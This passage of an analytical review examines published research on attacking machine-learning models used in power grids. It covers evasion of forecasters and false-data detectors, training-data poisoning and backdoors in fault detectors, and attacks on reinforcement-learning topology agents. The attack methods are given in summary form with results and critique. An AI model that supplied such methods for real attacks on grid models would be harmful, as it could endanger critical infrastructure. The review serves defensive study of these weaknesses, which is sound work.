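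Chen and colleagues were among the first to test evasion attacks on models for power data other than state estimation. They trained one model to forecast a building's electricity use and another to classify disturbances in a voltage signal. They prepared each attack on a substitute model and then applied it to the real one.

The building was a simulated 12-storey office block in Seattle with 16 zones, modelled over a year in ten-minute steps. A small recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, forecast the building's energy use from inputs such as temperatures, thermostat settings and the number of occupants. Chen and colleagues set aside two months of data for testing and reported the attack's effect on one week. They changed the 10% of input entries to which the substitute's loss was most sensitive.

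| Strength of the attack (ε) | Average change in temperature inputs | Average change in occupancy inputs | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0% | 0% | 5.29% |
| 0.01 | 0.35% | 2.44% | 25.90% |
| 0.03 | 1.07% | 6.94% | 31.55% |
| 0.05 | 1.86% | 12.36% | 55.37% |

The weakest attack increased the error almost fivefold and the strongest more than tenfold. The small changes in the inputs are averages over all entries, including those that the attack did not touch, so the altered entries probably changed considerably more. The formula that Chen and colleagues print also multiplies ε by the gradient instead of its sign, so ε does not strictly limit the change to any one entry.

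For the second model, they created 800 voltage signals, 200 from each of four classes: normal signals, sags (temporary drops in voltage), impulses and distortion. A quarter of the signals served as the test set. A three-layer network classified 97.5% of the test signals correctly. When the attack changed 40% of the entries in each signal with ε at 0.1, accuracy fell to 67.5%.

In the introduction to the same paper, Chen and colleagues report that the model misclassified over 70% of the altered signals. This must refer to a different test, because an accuracy of 67.5% means that the model misclassified only 32.5%. They tried several strengths of attack, so the 70% figure may come from a stronger one, but they do not say which. The 67.5% figure is more reliable because they state the settings that produced it.

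The paper describes the attack as black-box because the attacker never sees the target model. However, the attacker has the data needed to train a good substitute, which NIST would treat as grey-box knowledge. The paper also reports no comparison with random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the forecast error comes from the direction of the changes and how much from a model that was already fragile. The experiments used one simulated building and a small set of artificial signals. They show that the attack can work on this kind of data, but the percentages are weak evidence of its effect on a national load forecast.

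### What power data forbid

Changes to grid measurements that ignore the laws of physics can produce impossible readings, whereas a photograph with a few altered pixels is still a possible photograph. Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker has to get past the operator's existing detectors, including bad data detection, as well as any human observer.

In the network of three substations, the readings agree only if the third equals the first minus the second, so a hidden change must have the form Hc = (c₁, c₂, c₁ − c₂). Suppose a linear model uses these readings and the attacker can change each one by at most 0.02. The table gives the largest possible change in the score for three sets of weights.

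| Weights of the model | Changes are free | Changes must be consistent |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.06 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With weights (1, −1, −1), a physically consistent attack changes the score by c₁ − c₂ − (c₁ − c₂), which is always zero, so the attack cannot work. With weights (1, 1, 0), the attacker can raise the first two readings by 0.02 and leave the third alone. These changes are physically consistent, so requiring consistency gives no protection. The effect of physical limits therefore depends on whether the model is sensitive to changes that the grid's equations permit. A test that lets the attacker change every reading freely can greatly overstate the danger to one model and be accurate for another.

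In practice, bad data detection tolerates small inconsistencies. If meter errors have a standard deviation of 0.005 and the original readings fit perfectly, the 5% test allows the third reading to differ from the first minus the second by up to about 0.017. The attacker could then move the first model's score by up to 0.017, less than a third of the 0.06 possible without the test.

Experiments on larger networks give similar results. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) compares how well the gradient-sign method works against an image classifier and against a trained detector of false data injection. It concludes that changes that are highly effective on images may fail against the detector once they must satisfy the grid's physical constraints and stay hidden. Vassilev and colleagues also report that attacks designed for images often produce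 impossible data when applied to computer network traffic.

But an attacker can build the physical limits into the search. *ConAML* (2020) does this for a simulated network with 39 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. It describes false measurements that pass both the residual test and a trained detector. Physical limits make the attacker's task harder, but a failed gradient-sign attack is not good evidence that a model is safe.

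The attacker also has limited time. A control centre receives new readings every few seconds, and a change calculated for one set may not suit the next, whereas someone altering an image can work on it for as long as necessary before submitting it. The altered readings must also form a believable sequence, since a flow that jumps and then returns to normal may attract attention. Researchers have found single patterns that mislead an image classifier when added to most images. A similar pattern for grid data would save the attacker from recalculating if it stayed physically consistent as the grid changed.

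Finally, an attacker who wants to disrupt a grid must do more than cause a wrong output, which is all that an attack on an image classifier requires. A false "secure" label does no harm if the grid is comfortably within its limits or if the operator runs a full simulation anyway. Similarly, the 2026 technical report notes that the extra changes used to hide false data injection from a trained detector must not cancel the false shift in the estimated state, or the attack will have no effect.

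These limits are weakest for attacks on forecasts. No network equation connects tomorrow's temperature to the number of people in a building, so the attack that Chen and colleagues used on the office block would not have to pass a residual test. An operator could compare the inputs with other weather sources or with recent values, but small changes might well go unnoticed.

### Corrupted training data

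Evasion requires the attacker to alter an input each time, whereas poisoning can affect every output until engineers retrain the model on clean data. Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found in *Data Poisoning* that there is much less research on poisoning than on evasion in power systems, which they attribute to a common assumption that training data are secure.

The assumption is reasonable for a model trained once on carefully kept records, but weaker for one retrained on recent measurements. Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem for detectors of attacks on industrial control systems. Engineers often retrain these detectors because the equipment's normal behaviour slowly changes. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the detector accept them, so it may miss a later attack that produces similar signals.

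Federated learning gives an attacker another way to corrupt a model. Several participants train a shared model by sending parameter updates to a central server, while each keeps its own data. This suits load forecasting because customers may not want to share their consumption records. However, the server cannot inspect the data behind an update, so a compromised participant can send false updates. The review by Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues cites an experiment with this attack on a load-forecasting model, together with a method for detecting the false updates.

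Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, tested poisoning on models that replace an exact solver for optimal power flow. They used 200 examples from a simulated 200-bus network, modelled with the DC approximation. Each example paired the demand across the network with the cheapest permitted generator outputs. The attacker knew the data and roughly how the models worked, and altered the demand figures by up to 75% in the direction that increased the models' loss.

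The three models handle the grid's limits differently. The penalty model is trained with a loss that rises when its outputs violate a limit, but nothing prevents violations in use. DC3 corrects the output in steps that move it towards meeting the limits. LOOP-LC converts every output into one that meets them.

| Model | Cost gap, clean data | Cost gap, poisoned data | Average violation, clean data | Average violation, poisoned data |
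|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.11 | 2.20 | 0.06 | 29.95 |
| DC3 | 0.02 | 2.77 | 0.10 | 33.26 |
| LOOP-LC | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

The cost gap is the average difference from the true optimum, as a fraction of that optimum, so 2.20 means 220%. The violation is the average distance between the output and the nearest permitted solution, and the paper gives no unit for it. LOOP-LC never violated the constraints because its design prevents this whatever the model has learned. Its cost gap still almost tripled, so an operator using it would have a workable but more expensive plan.

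This was a severe attack. The paper does not state what share of the training data the attacker changed, but its description implies that all the demand inputs were altered. Agah and colleagues argue that an operator would notice values that doubled or fell to zero, but would struggle to spot changes of 75% because most values in their dataset were very small. However, a simple comparison with recorded demand would probably reveal changes of this size. The paper also does not compare the attack with random corruption of the same size, which might have caused much of the same damage. The difference between the models is more informative, because all three received equally large changes and only the one with built-in limits kept its outputs within them.

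A backdoor is harder to find by checking accuracy, because the model behaves almost normally until the trigger appears. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that detects abnormal voltages. They simulated a standard 123-bus test grid for local distribution and trained the model to match measurements with short descriptions of the grid's condition. They also trained a second model, the trigger generator, to make small changes to the measurements.

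In the main test, they added the trigger to examples without a fault and kept the correct label, "no fault", so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. The model learned to associate the trigger with normal operation, so it would also report "no fault" when the attacker added the trigger to measurements from a real fault. On clean data, the backdoored model had an average accuracy of 0.84 across versions with 10%, 20% and 30% of the training data altered, compared with 0.87 for the clean model. An engineer could easily mistake such a small drop for ordinary variation between training runs.

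Jean and Kuniyilh report that the attack worked with 10% of the data altered and became more effective as the share rose to 40%. They give no success rate, only graphs of the detector's performance on each type of fault. Even 10% is a large share of the training data for an outsider to control. The attacker must also take part in training or receive information about the loss, and later control devices in the grid to add the trigger. Backdoors are the only attacks in the NIST taxonomy that need control of both the training data and the inputs to the deployed model. Someone with that much access might be able to suppress a fault alarm by simpler means.

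*Mind the Intention* (2026) proposes GridTroj, a backdoor for models that forecast local demand or generation in a distribution network. In earlier backdoors for forecasting models, the attacker trains the model to output a chosen false pattern when the trigger appears. With GridTroj, the attacker chooses the false forecast for its effect on the program that uses it to plan the network's operation. The size of the forecast error is therefore a poor guide to the harm. An error of a few percent could lead to an overload when a line is near capacity, while a much larger error might change nothing when the network is lightly loaded.

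## Is a trained model an attack surface of its own?

An attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can influence a system. Like any new program, a trained model enlarges it by adding servers, software libraries and data connections that an intruder could exploit. The stronger claim is that the model itself adds a weakness, which would remain even if all of these were secure. One way to test this claim is to imagine two grids that are identical except that one uses a trained model for a certain job and the other uses a conventional program. The model is an attack surface of its own if the same attacker can do more harm in the grid with the model, or the same harm with less access.

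The argument for the claim has four premises:

1. A model's behaviour lies in its fitted parameters, so it can fail while its code and hardware work as designed.
2. An attacker can find inputs or training data that cause such failures and pass the operator's existing checks.
3. The access this requires is within an attacker's reach, and is sometimes less than an intrusion requires.
4. Patches, access control and malware signatures do not remove the weakness.

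### Failures without a fault in the code

A trained model can fail while its code is intact, as the poisoned dispatch models did. This is not unique to trained models, because least-squares estimation can fail the same way under false data injection.

Engineers can write down every measurement change that leaves the linear estimator's residual unchanged, because all of these changes have the form Hc. They have no comparable formula for the inputs that mislead a neural network, so they have to search for them. Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning Without Adversarial Training* that engineers cannot cover every attack when they train a learned state estimator, because real attacks are rare, staging them on a working grid is unsafe, and there are too many possible combinations.

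There is good evidence, at least in simulation, that harmful inputs can pass the existing checks. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to recognise falsified readings in a simulated 14-bus grid. All the false readings had the form Hc, so the residual stayed at the level of ordinary meter noise. The attacker then tried many versions of c over eight rounds, each time continuing from the version the detector rated least suspicious. The detector's score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.97 to 0.33. In a variant where some lines had no meters, the detector caught only 26% of the false readings. However, the attacker must see the detector's rating of every attempt, which an outsider normally could not.

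Attackers can also aim for a particular wrong number. *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* treated a forecast attack as an attempt to make the error large, but *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) also covers an attacker who picks a false value and looks for the input change that brings the model's output closest to it. A plausible forecast that is slightly too low may be more useful to an attacker than an absurd one.

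But the premise does not hold for every model and every state of the grid. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which power balance, equipment limits and bad data detection made a learned security assessment harder to mislead. Engineers therefore have to test the premise for each model, with that model's own checks in place.

### What a realistic attacker has

Much of the published work assumes a powerful attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that most studies assume the attacker has complete information about the power system and the model's inputs, and that very few limit what the attacker can do. *HKD-ACPA* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that need either access to the model itself or repeated queries to it.

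Studies vary more in how much they assume the attacker knows about the model itself. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2024) surveyed 34 papers. Ten considered only a white-box attacker, eight only a black-box one and six only a grey-box one, while the other ten compared several. So 24 of the 34 tested at least one attacker without full knowledge of the model. Individual results warrant caution, because when Sánchez and colleagues tried to reproduce published results, they ran into missing files, missing modules and incompatible software. They confirmed the claims of one paper after obtaining its code on request and got slightly different results for another.

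Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek, in *Penetrating the Power Grid*, set out to build a more realistic attacker. They adopt a scheme that asks about five things:

- whether the attacker can read or change the training data
- which input features the attacker knows
- how much the attacker knows about the trained model
- whether the attacker can see the model's response to an input, and how often
- whether the attacker can alter the actual network traffic or only the numbers computed from it

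The attacker in the study is an insider with physical and administrative access to the grid's network, who knows the detector's input features but not its algorithm. The insider uses a transfer attack without querying the real detector. Three common models served as the real detectors and classified records from a power-system test bed as malicious or benign. The table gives their accuracy under the fast gradient sign method for different values of the limit ε.

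| Classifier | No attack | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 94.6% | 92.4% | 88.0% | 72.0% |
| Random forest | 84.7% | 82.7% | 78.4% | 68.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.9% | 32.1% |

Half of the records were malicious, and Naive Bayes classified them hardly better than random guessing before the attack. For the other two classifiers, the smallest change reduced accuracy by only about two percentage points. But XGBoost's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.93 to 0.75. A second method, which concentrates on the inputs that most influence the classifier, reduced accuracy to 70.9% for XGBoost and 64.2% for random forest. Mutua and colleagues recommend small changes because large ones are easier to notice, and they say the second method can succeed with small changes. However, they do not report how large its changes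 were in this test, so it is unclear how easily an operator would notice them.

The attacker also has better data than the description suggests. Mutua and colleagues gave the attacker half of the dataset, with the same balance of malicious and benign records as the defender's half. They suggest that an insider could collect such data by listening to network traffic. But captured traffic is unlabeled, and on a normal day almost all of it would be benign.

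This research does little to support the idea that attacking a model requires less access than an intrusion. An insider with administrative rights has more access than the attackers in Poland had when they started. The idea is more convincing for data that originate outside the operator's network, because an attacker can corrupt them without entering a control centre. Zhang and colleagues list weather services and other third-party sources among the inputs an attacker might corrupt, and note that a customer can tamper with the smart meter at home.

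Researchers disagree about how much an attacker's limited knowledge protects a grid. *QSTAformer* (2025) does not test black-box attacks, on the grounds that they need many queries, which are inefficient and easy to detect in critical infrastructure. That is fair for attacks that depend on queries, but Mutua and colleagues needed none. The attacker in *HKD-ACPA* also makes no queries and has only local measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs, though such a record could be hard to obtain.

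Attackers may be hindered more by not knowing the grid than by not knowing the model. Hoque and colleagues varied how much of the falsified data the attacker could make consistent with the network equations. Attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect, because they made large, mutually inconsistent changes. Only attackers who knew the grid's whole layout, the least common kind, could shrink the residual to the noise level, which made them the most dangerous in this experiment.

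White-box tests are still useful for finding the worst case, but their success rates don't measure the chance that a real attack would work. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) shows how researchers can prevent this confusion. It specifies what the attacker knows about each type of model, states that its main tests do not enforce the power-flow equations, and adds tests on simulated grids in which the attacker satisfies those equations.

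### What conventional defences leave in place

Conventional security reduces the danger because access control can keep an attacker away from a model's inputs. But it does not change how the model responds if an attacker gets through or if false data arrive from a source the operator does not control.

A patch cannot help when the code contains no mistake. Retraining is the nearest equivalent, but it is a weaker remedy than a good patch, which closes a coding flaw completely. When Hoque and colleagues retrained their detector on examples of the attack, it caught 53% of the false readings instead of 26%, but its score on data without this evasion fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

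Malware signatures do not help either, because a false reading is a number and contains no malicious program. Tools that watch network traffic for unusual behaviour can also miss false readings. Hoque and colleagues tested one on recorded traffic in IEC 104, a protocol that control centres use to communicate with substations. The detector read only the messages' headers, which identify the type of message but not the reported value. It flagged 98% of the two-minute intervals in which an attacker blocked reports, but only 11% of those in which the attacker changed values. It would also have raised about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift. A better model could not reliably detect changed values from the headers, because the headers do not contain them. A detector that also read the messages' contents might do better.

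Official guidance partly supports the idea that a trained model is an attack surface of its own. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, wrote joint guidance with seven partner agencies on AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. They state that traditional risks and protections still apply to AI systems and that AI adds risks of its own, including manipulation of data and models. They also warn that AI may create "new attack surfaces", but mainly by adding complexity and connections reachable from the internet, which any networked program could do.

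The table compares the three kinds of attack. Many real operations would combine them, for example by using a stolen password to reach the readings that feed a model.

| | Conventional attack | False data injection | Attack on a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker exploits | Software flaws, passwords, weak protocols or hardware | A residual test that checks only whether readings agree | Errors in what the model has learned, or training that accepts false data |
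| Access needed | A way to run programs, log in or send commands | Control over a suitable set of readings | Control over some inputs or training data; for some attacks, also the model's outputs |
| Knowledge needed | Accounts, software and equipment | Network layout and line data, or enough recordings to infer them; often the current state | The model or data for a substitute; also the network equations if the inputs must satisfy them |
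| Trace left | Logins, files and commands, unless the attacker erases them | Readings that differ from the meters' true values, with a normal residual | Altered inputs or training records; the model's accuracy may look normal |
| How testers find it | Code review, scans for known flaws, trial intrusions | Mathematical analysis of which meters permit a hidden change | Searches for harmful inputs, or formal verification over a limited range |
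| How engineers repair it | Patches, new passwords, separated networks, clean backups | Protected meters and independent measurements | Retraining, limits on outputs, independent checks, or a return to conventional software |

The biggest practical difference between a trained model and the linear estimator is in testing. Analysis of the linear estimator can establish that protecting a certain set of meters rules out hidden attacks. For a trained model, a search that finds no harmful inputs does not show that none exist. Formal verification can give a similar guarantee, but only for the range of inputs that the proof covers.

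### The same false readings in two estimators

Sánchez and colleagues call adversarial attacks "a refined form of False Data Injection". If that is all they are, trained models may add nothing to a problem that grid operators have known about since 2009. An added vulnerability is hardest to show in state estimation, because the classical method is also easy to deceive. A fair comparison sends the same false readings to a classical and a learned estimator and counts only the learned estimator's additional error as the model's contribution.

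The network of three substations is small enough to do this by hand. Least squares estimates the angle at B as

(2z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/3

Suppose that engineers train a linear model to estimate the same angle, using simulated readings without noise. In those readings z₃ always equals z₁ − z₂, so any formula of the form

(1 − t)z₁ + tz₂ + tz₃

gives exactly the right answer, z₁, for every training example. Least squares has t = 1/3. Training could also end at t = −1, which gives 2z₁ − z₂ − z₃. The loss is zero either way, so a test on clean data cannot tell the two estimators apart.

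In this example, the same residual test screens the readings for both estimators. The true readings are (0.10, 0.05, 0.05), the meter errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the test rejects readings when ‖r‖²/σ² exceeds 3.84.

| Added to the readings | ‖r‖²/σ² | Error of least squares | Error of the learned estimator | Additional error from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0, 0.02) | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
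| (0.02, 0, 0) | 1.3 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| (0.01, −0.01, −0.01) | 3.0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

All three falsifications pass the test. The change (0.02, 0, 0.02) is ordinary false data injection. The altered readings exactly match another possible state, so both estimators are wrong by the same amount for any value of t, and the model adds nothing to the harm. When the attacker raises only the first reading, the model causes two thirds of the error. The change (0.01, −0.01, −0.01) leaves the least-squares estimate unchanged but moves the learned estimate from 0.10 to 0.14, so the model causes all of the harm.

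The example is deliberately unfavourable to the learned estimator. Noise in the training data would push t towards 1/3. Engineers who tested the estimator with random meter noise would also notice that its typical error was three times that of least squares. Such a test is less likely to reveal the weakness in a nonlinear model with thousands of inputs.

The first row of the table also holds for realistic estimators. Hoque and colleagues sent consistent false readings to a classical estimator that used the full AC equations for a simulated 14-bus grid, and moved the estimated angle at one bus by 4° without triggering an alarm. If a learned estimator made the same 4° error on the same readings, machine learning would not be to blame.

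A grid's exposure to false readings can also depend on the choice of estimator, even where no trained model is involved. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) describes false readings that pass the usual test after least-squares estimation. A more robust conventional estimator stopped them when they lowered one bus's voltage by 30%, but they passed in 95.2% of 1,000 simulated runs when they lowered it by 20%.

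A learned estimator's error under attack also depends on how it was trained. Falas and colleagues trained neural networks both to match known states and to satisfy the power-flow equations. On stealthy false data in a simulated 118-bus grid, a network that adjusted the balance between these two aims during training had an average error 55% lower than one with a fixed balance. This suggests that a substantial part of the less accurate network's error came from its training. Both networks were learned estimators, so the result does not show whether least squares would have done better or worse. A learned estimator might do better than least squares if it had learned that the false state was unusual for the grid.

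*LESSON* (2024), like the earlier *ConAML*, describes attacks that keep the residual unchanged and also evade a neural network that looks for false data. If an operator adds such a network to the residual test and an attacker evades both, the network has added no protection, but the grid is no worse off than with the residual test alone. The network does create a new way to do harm if operators drop other checks because they trust it, or if an attacker can make it raise false alarms that lead operators to discard good readings.

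The sceptic is right about consistent false data sent to an estimator, where the trained model may add no vulnerability of its own. That argument does not cover false data that a classical estimator would largely cancel out, or models that forecast demand or assess stability, because the error in those cases depends on what the model has learned.

### Easier ways to do harm

Someone who can falsify a substation's readings may also be able to open its breakers. An intruder who can open breakers could do little more damage by attacking a trained model. The attackers in Ukraine did not need to corrupt a forecast, and attacking a model would only have slowed them down.

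A model could still make the damage from an attack harder to notice. An open breaker shows up on the operator's screen at once, whereas a demand forecast that is slightly too low every evening can look like ordinary error for weeks. Many people who can change data, such as a weather company's employee, a customer with a smart meter or a contractor who maintains the archive of training data, may also have no way to operate a breaker. The model gives them some influence over the grid, and how much depends on what the operator does with its output.

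### From a wrong output to a blackout

Mutua and colleagues point out that deceiving a model does not guarantee a successful attack. Operators, other programs and protection relays usually stand between a wrong output and a blackout. Relays are particularly hard to deceive through a control-room model because they act on their own local measurements. If a wrong recommendation overloads a line, a relay or an operator may disconnect it before the damage becomes permanent. But the line's power then moves to other lines, so protection limits damage to equipment but does not guarantee that customers keep their supply.

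Human approval gives little protection if the operator checks a plan against the same falsified readings, and some systems, such as Swissgrid's Optimizer, don't require it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They add that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. These safeguards make a blackout from a single wrong output unlikely, but a more expensive dispatch or a smaller safety margin could easily go undetected.

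### The lack of known incidents

As of early October 2026, the main investigations and reviews cited so far describe no attack on a trained model in a working grid. The investigators in Ukraine and Poland found none. The real events that Zhang and colleagues discuss include two conventional attacks, malware in Mumbai's energy management system and ransomware at a renewable energy company in 2021. Mutua and colleagues describe a May 2023 campaign against 22 Danish energy organisations, in which the attackers got in through firewall flaws. CISA and ASD's ACSC name no incident in their guidance. None of these documents is a systematic search for attacks on models, so an isolated case may have appeared elsewhere.

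The lack of cases is meaningful evidence that attackers currently prefer other methods. Few have a reason to study a grid operator's forecasting model as long as default passwords give them access to its substations. The lack of cases is weaker evidence about what attackers could do, because few grids are known to let trained models make consequential decisions, and so there have been few targets worth attacking. Investigators could also miss such an attack, since it need not leave malware or suspicious commands behind and the operator might record it as a bad forecast.

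## Attacks on agents that choose the grid's topology

A reinforcement-learning agent for topology optimisation could affect the grid more directly than a forecast, because its output is a switching action. These agents still appear to run only in simulation, so researchers can attack them safely and measure effects that matter to operators, such as how much sooner the grid blacks out.

### Why the task invites learning

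An operator can divide five connections (lines, generators or loads) between a substation's two busbars in 16 ways. Ten such substations allow 16¹⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) count about 1.88 × 10²¹ topologies for a test grid with 36 substations and 59 lines in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*. A program that checked a million of these per second would need about 60 million years to check them all. TenneT's GridOptions can compute every permitted arrangement because it covers only nine controllable substations.

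An agent does most of its computing during training, and each later decision needs only a quick calculation. But nobody knows the best action in most situations, so engineers can only judge the agent's choices by simulating their effects.

### The competitions and the Grid2Op simulator

Much of this research uses "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN), a series of competitions in which teams submit agents to keep a simulated grid running. The competitions use the open-source simulator Grid2Op. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the competition that tests robustness. All three worked at the French grid operator, RTE.

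An episode consists of steps, usually five minutes long:

1. The agent receives an observation, which lists the power flows, generator outputs, demand and switch positions.
2. It chooses an action. It can switch a line, regroup the connections in a substation, change the generators' outputs or do nothing.
3. The simulator calculates the new flows from the action and the next values of demand and generation.
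4. The simulator returns a reward and the next observation.

In Pan and colleagues' version, the reward at each step is a constant minus the cost of energy losses and of changes to generation. The reward is zero after a blackout, so an agent gets most of its reward by keeping the grid running and a little more by keeping these costs low. An episode ends at a blackout or at the end of the scenario, which lasts 864 steps (three days) in their tests.

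The competition converts results to a scale from −100 to 100. An agent scores −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that never acts, and 80 for completing the scenario. It can earn the remaining 20 points by reducing costs.

### Cutting lines and falsifying observations

An attacker can cause trouble for a topology agent by damaging the grid or by falsifying the data that the agent reads. If s is the state of the grid, π the agent's rule for choosing an action a, and f the physics that produces the next state s′, an ordinary step is

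a = π(s), s′ = f(s, a)

An attacker who cuts a line changes s itself. The agent then receives correct information about a damaged grid. An attacker who falsifies the observation leaves the grid alone and adds a change δ to what the agent reads:

a = π(s + δ), s′ = f(s, a)

Cutting a line would also make the grid harder to run for a human operator or a conventional program, so a blackout after a line attack is evidence of a weakness in the model only if another controller would have coped better. A false observation leaves the grid itself intact, so any additional harm comes from what the agent does or fails to do.

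In much of the research described as adversarial, the attacker only disconnects lines. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) let an "opponent" disconnect heavily loaded lines to imitate a worsening natural disaster. In *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to respond to worst-case attacks on the grid. Both papers treat the trained model as part of the defence, so they provide little evidence about attacks on the model itself.

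### What line attacks show about the agents

The opponent that Omnes and colleagues designed for the 2020 NeurIPS competition could disconnect one line for four hours, at most once a day. It chose among ten lines that also went out of service for maintenance. It attacked at random times and favoured lines that were more heavily loaded than usual. The competition at that year's WCCI conference had no opponent but was otherwise very similar, so Omnes and colleagues ran the same agents in both.

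| Agent | Opponent in the competition it came from | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | Yes | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| binbinchen | Yes | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| lujixiang | Yes | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| zenghsh3 | No | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Simple rule that reconnects lines | Not applicable | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The agent from the competition that had no opponent lost two thirds of its score when lines began to fail. Omnes and colleagues caution that one such agent is too few for a firm conclusion. All four agents still outscored the simple rule, so these results do not show that the grid would have been safer without a trained model. But the rule is easy to beat, and a good conventional search program would have been a fairer comparison.

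Pan and colleagues replaced the random opponent with a second agent, which they trained by rewarding it for reducing the first agent's reward. It learned which line to cut in each state. They allowed it to cut about a sixth of the lines, at intervals of 50 steps, and excluded lines whose loss would cause an immediate blackout. The targets included the winners of the 2020 WCCI and NeurIPS competitions, which Pan and colleagues call the KAIST and PARL agents. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864.

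| Attacker | KAIST agent, 14-bus grid | KAIST agent, 36 substations | PARL agent, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Cuts a random line | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Trained to choose the line | 160 | 35 | 7 |

The trained attacker reduced the KAIST agent's score on the larger grid from 41 to −81 and the PARL agent's total reward by 99%. Random line cuts account for most of this damage, including, on the larger grid, 97% of the KAIST agent's loss of survival time and 89% of the PARL agent's. The agents coped badly with losing almost any of the permitted lines, and choosing the line cleverly made this somewhat worse. Pan and colleagues' attackers could strike about every four hours instead of once a day, which may be why even the winner of a competition that included an opponent did so poorly.

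An attacker trained against one agent also worked against others. After training on the KAIST agent, it cut the survival of another competition entry, the NANYANG agent, from 451 steps to 98. An attacker trained on the NANYANG agent cut it only to 186. Pan and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned which lines are critical, not only how to exploit weaknesses specific to one agent. An experienced engineer would also know which lines are critical, so keeping the agent secret would give little protection. Under the same attack, the KAIST agent survived only 18 steps, although it did much better than the NANYANG agent when there was no attack, so a high score in normal conditions is a poor guide to robustness.

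Pan and colleagues then used adversarial training, in which they trained the KAIST agent further while the trained attacker cut lines. The agent's worst survival time in three evaluations under that attack rose from 46 to 333 steps. Without an attack, it completed all ten test scenarios. After training against random cuts instead, the agent lasted only 24 steps against the trained attacker. Even the best version had an average score of −39 under the strongest attack, so it was still far from keeping the grid running reliably.

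### Attacks on what the agent reads

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, falsified observations in simulated 14-bus and 118-bus grids. They looked for the changes that most reduced the agent's performance and the critical moments to make them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the altered inputs included generator outputs, loads, line flows, line status, the lines' thermal limits and the time of day. The critical changes reduced performance by 32.1%, a figure Zhang and colleagues quote without comparing it with the effect of random changes. The critical changes could also lead the agent to cut off part of the network.

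Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* that the attack needs full access to the agent's parameters. Their own attacker lacks this access but can read the agent's observations, submit altered versions and use the resulting actions to estimate the gradient. Their method took less than half a second per step on average, which is fast enough for a grid that the agent controls every five minutes, provided that the attacker can obtain the agent's responses.

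Chen and colleagues tested one topology agent, which they had trained in the L2RPN environment. They also attacked two agents that regulate voltage in a 39-bus grid by adjusting generators and batteries, and a conventional controller that plans with a simplified physical model of the grid. In the voltage tests, they limited both the attack's changes and the random noise to 5% of the normalised inputs.

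| Controller and measure | No attack | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology agent, total reward | 202.4 | 168.8 | 42.1 |
| Topology agent, steps survived | 17.9 | 14.4 | 4.9 |
| Voltage agent trained with PPO, average reward | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| Voltage agent trained with A2C, average reward | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| Conventional voltage controller, average reward | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |

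Random noise reduced the topology agent's reward by 17% and the attack reduced it by 79%, so most of the damage came from the direction of the changes. But the agent was weak even without an attack. It survived fewer than 18 steps, or about an hour and a half, whereas competition winners usually last for days. The spread of the survival times is also unclear, because Chen and colleagues report a standard deviation of 495 steps for the runs with random noise, which is impossible for 200 runs that average 14 steps. That figure may be the variance.

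The agent scores every available action and picks the one with the highest score. Chen and colleagues found that the top scores were often very close together, so slightly falsified data could alter the choice. Swapping two almost equally good actions does little harm, so an attacker who wants to cause damage has to push the agent towards a bad one.

The voltage results are closer to a test of whether the trained model adds a weakness, because a conventional controller did the same job. Under attack, its average reward fell by about 1, compared with 12.5 for the PPO agent and 6.8 for the A2C agent. This is good evidence that the trained agents were more sensitive to false observations in this task, but it is not conclusive because Chen and colleagues do not state whether they recalculated the attack for the conventional controller. The PPO agent also did better with random noise than without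 it, which suggests that the averages are imprecise. For topology, Chen and colleagues ran no comparison with a conventional controller.

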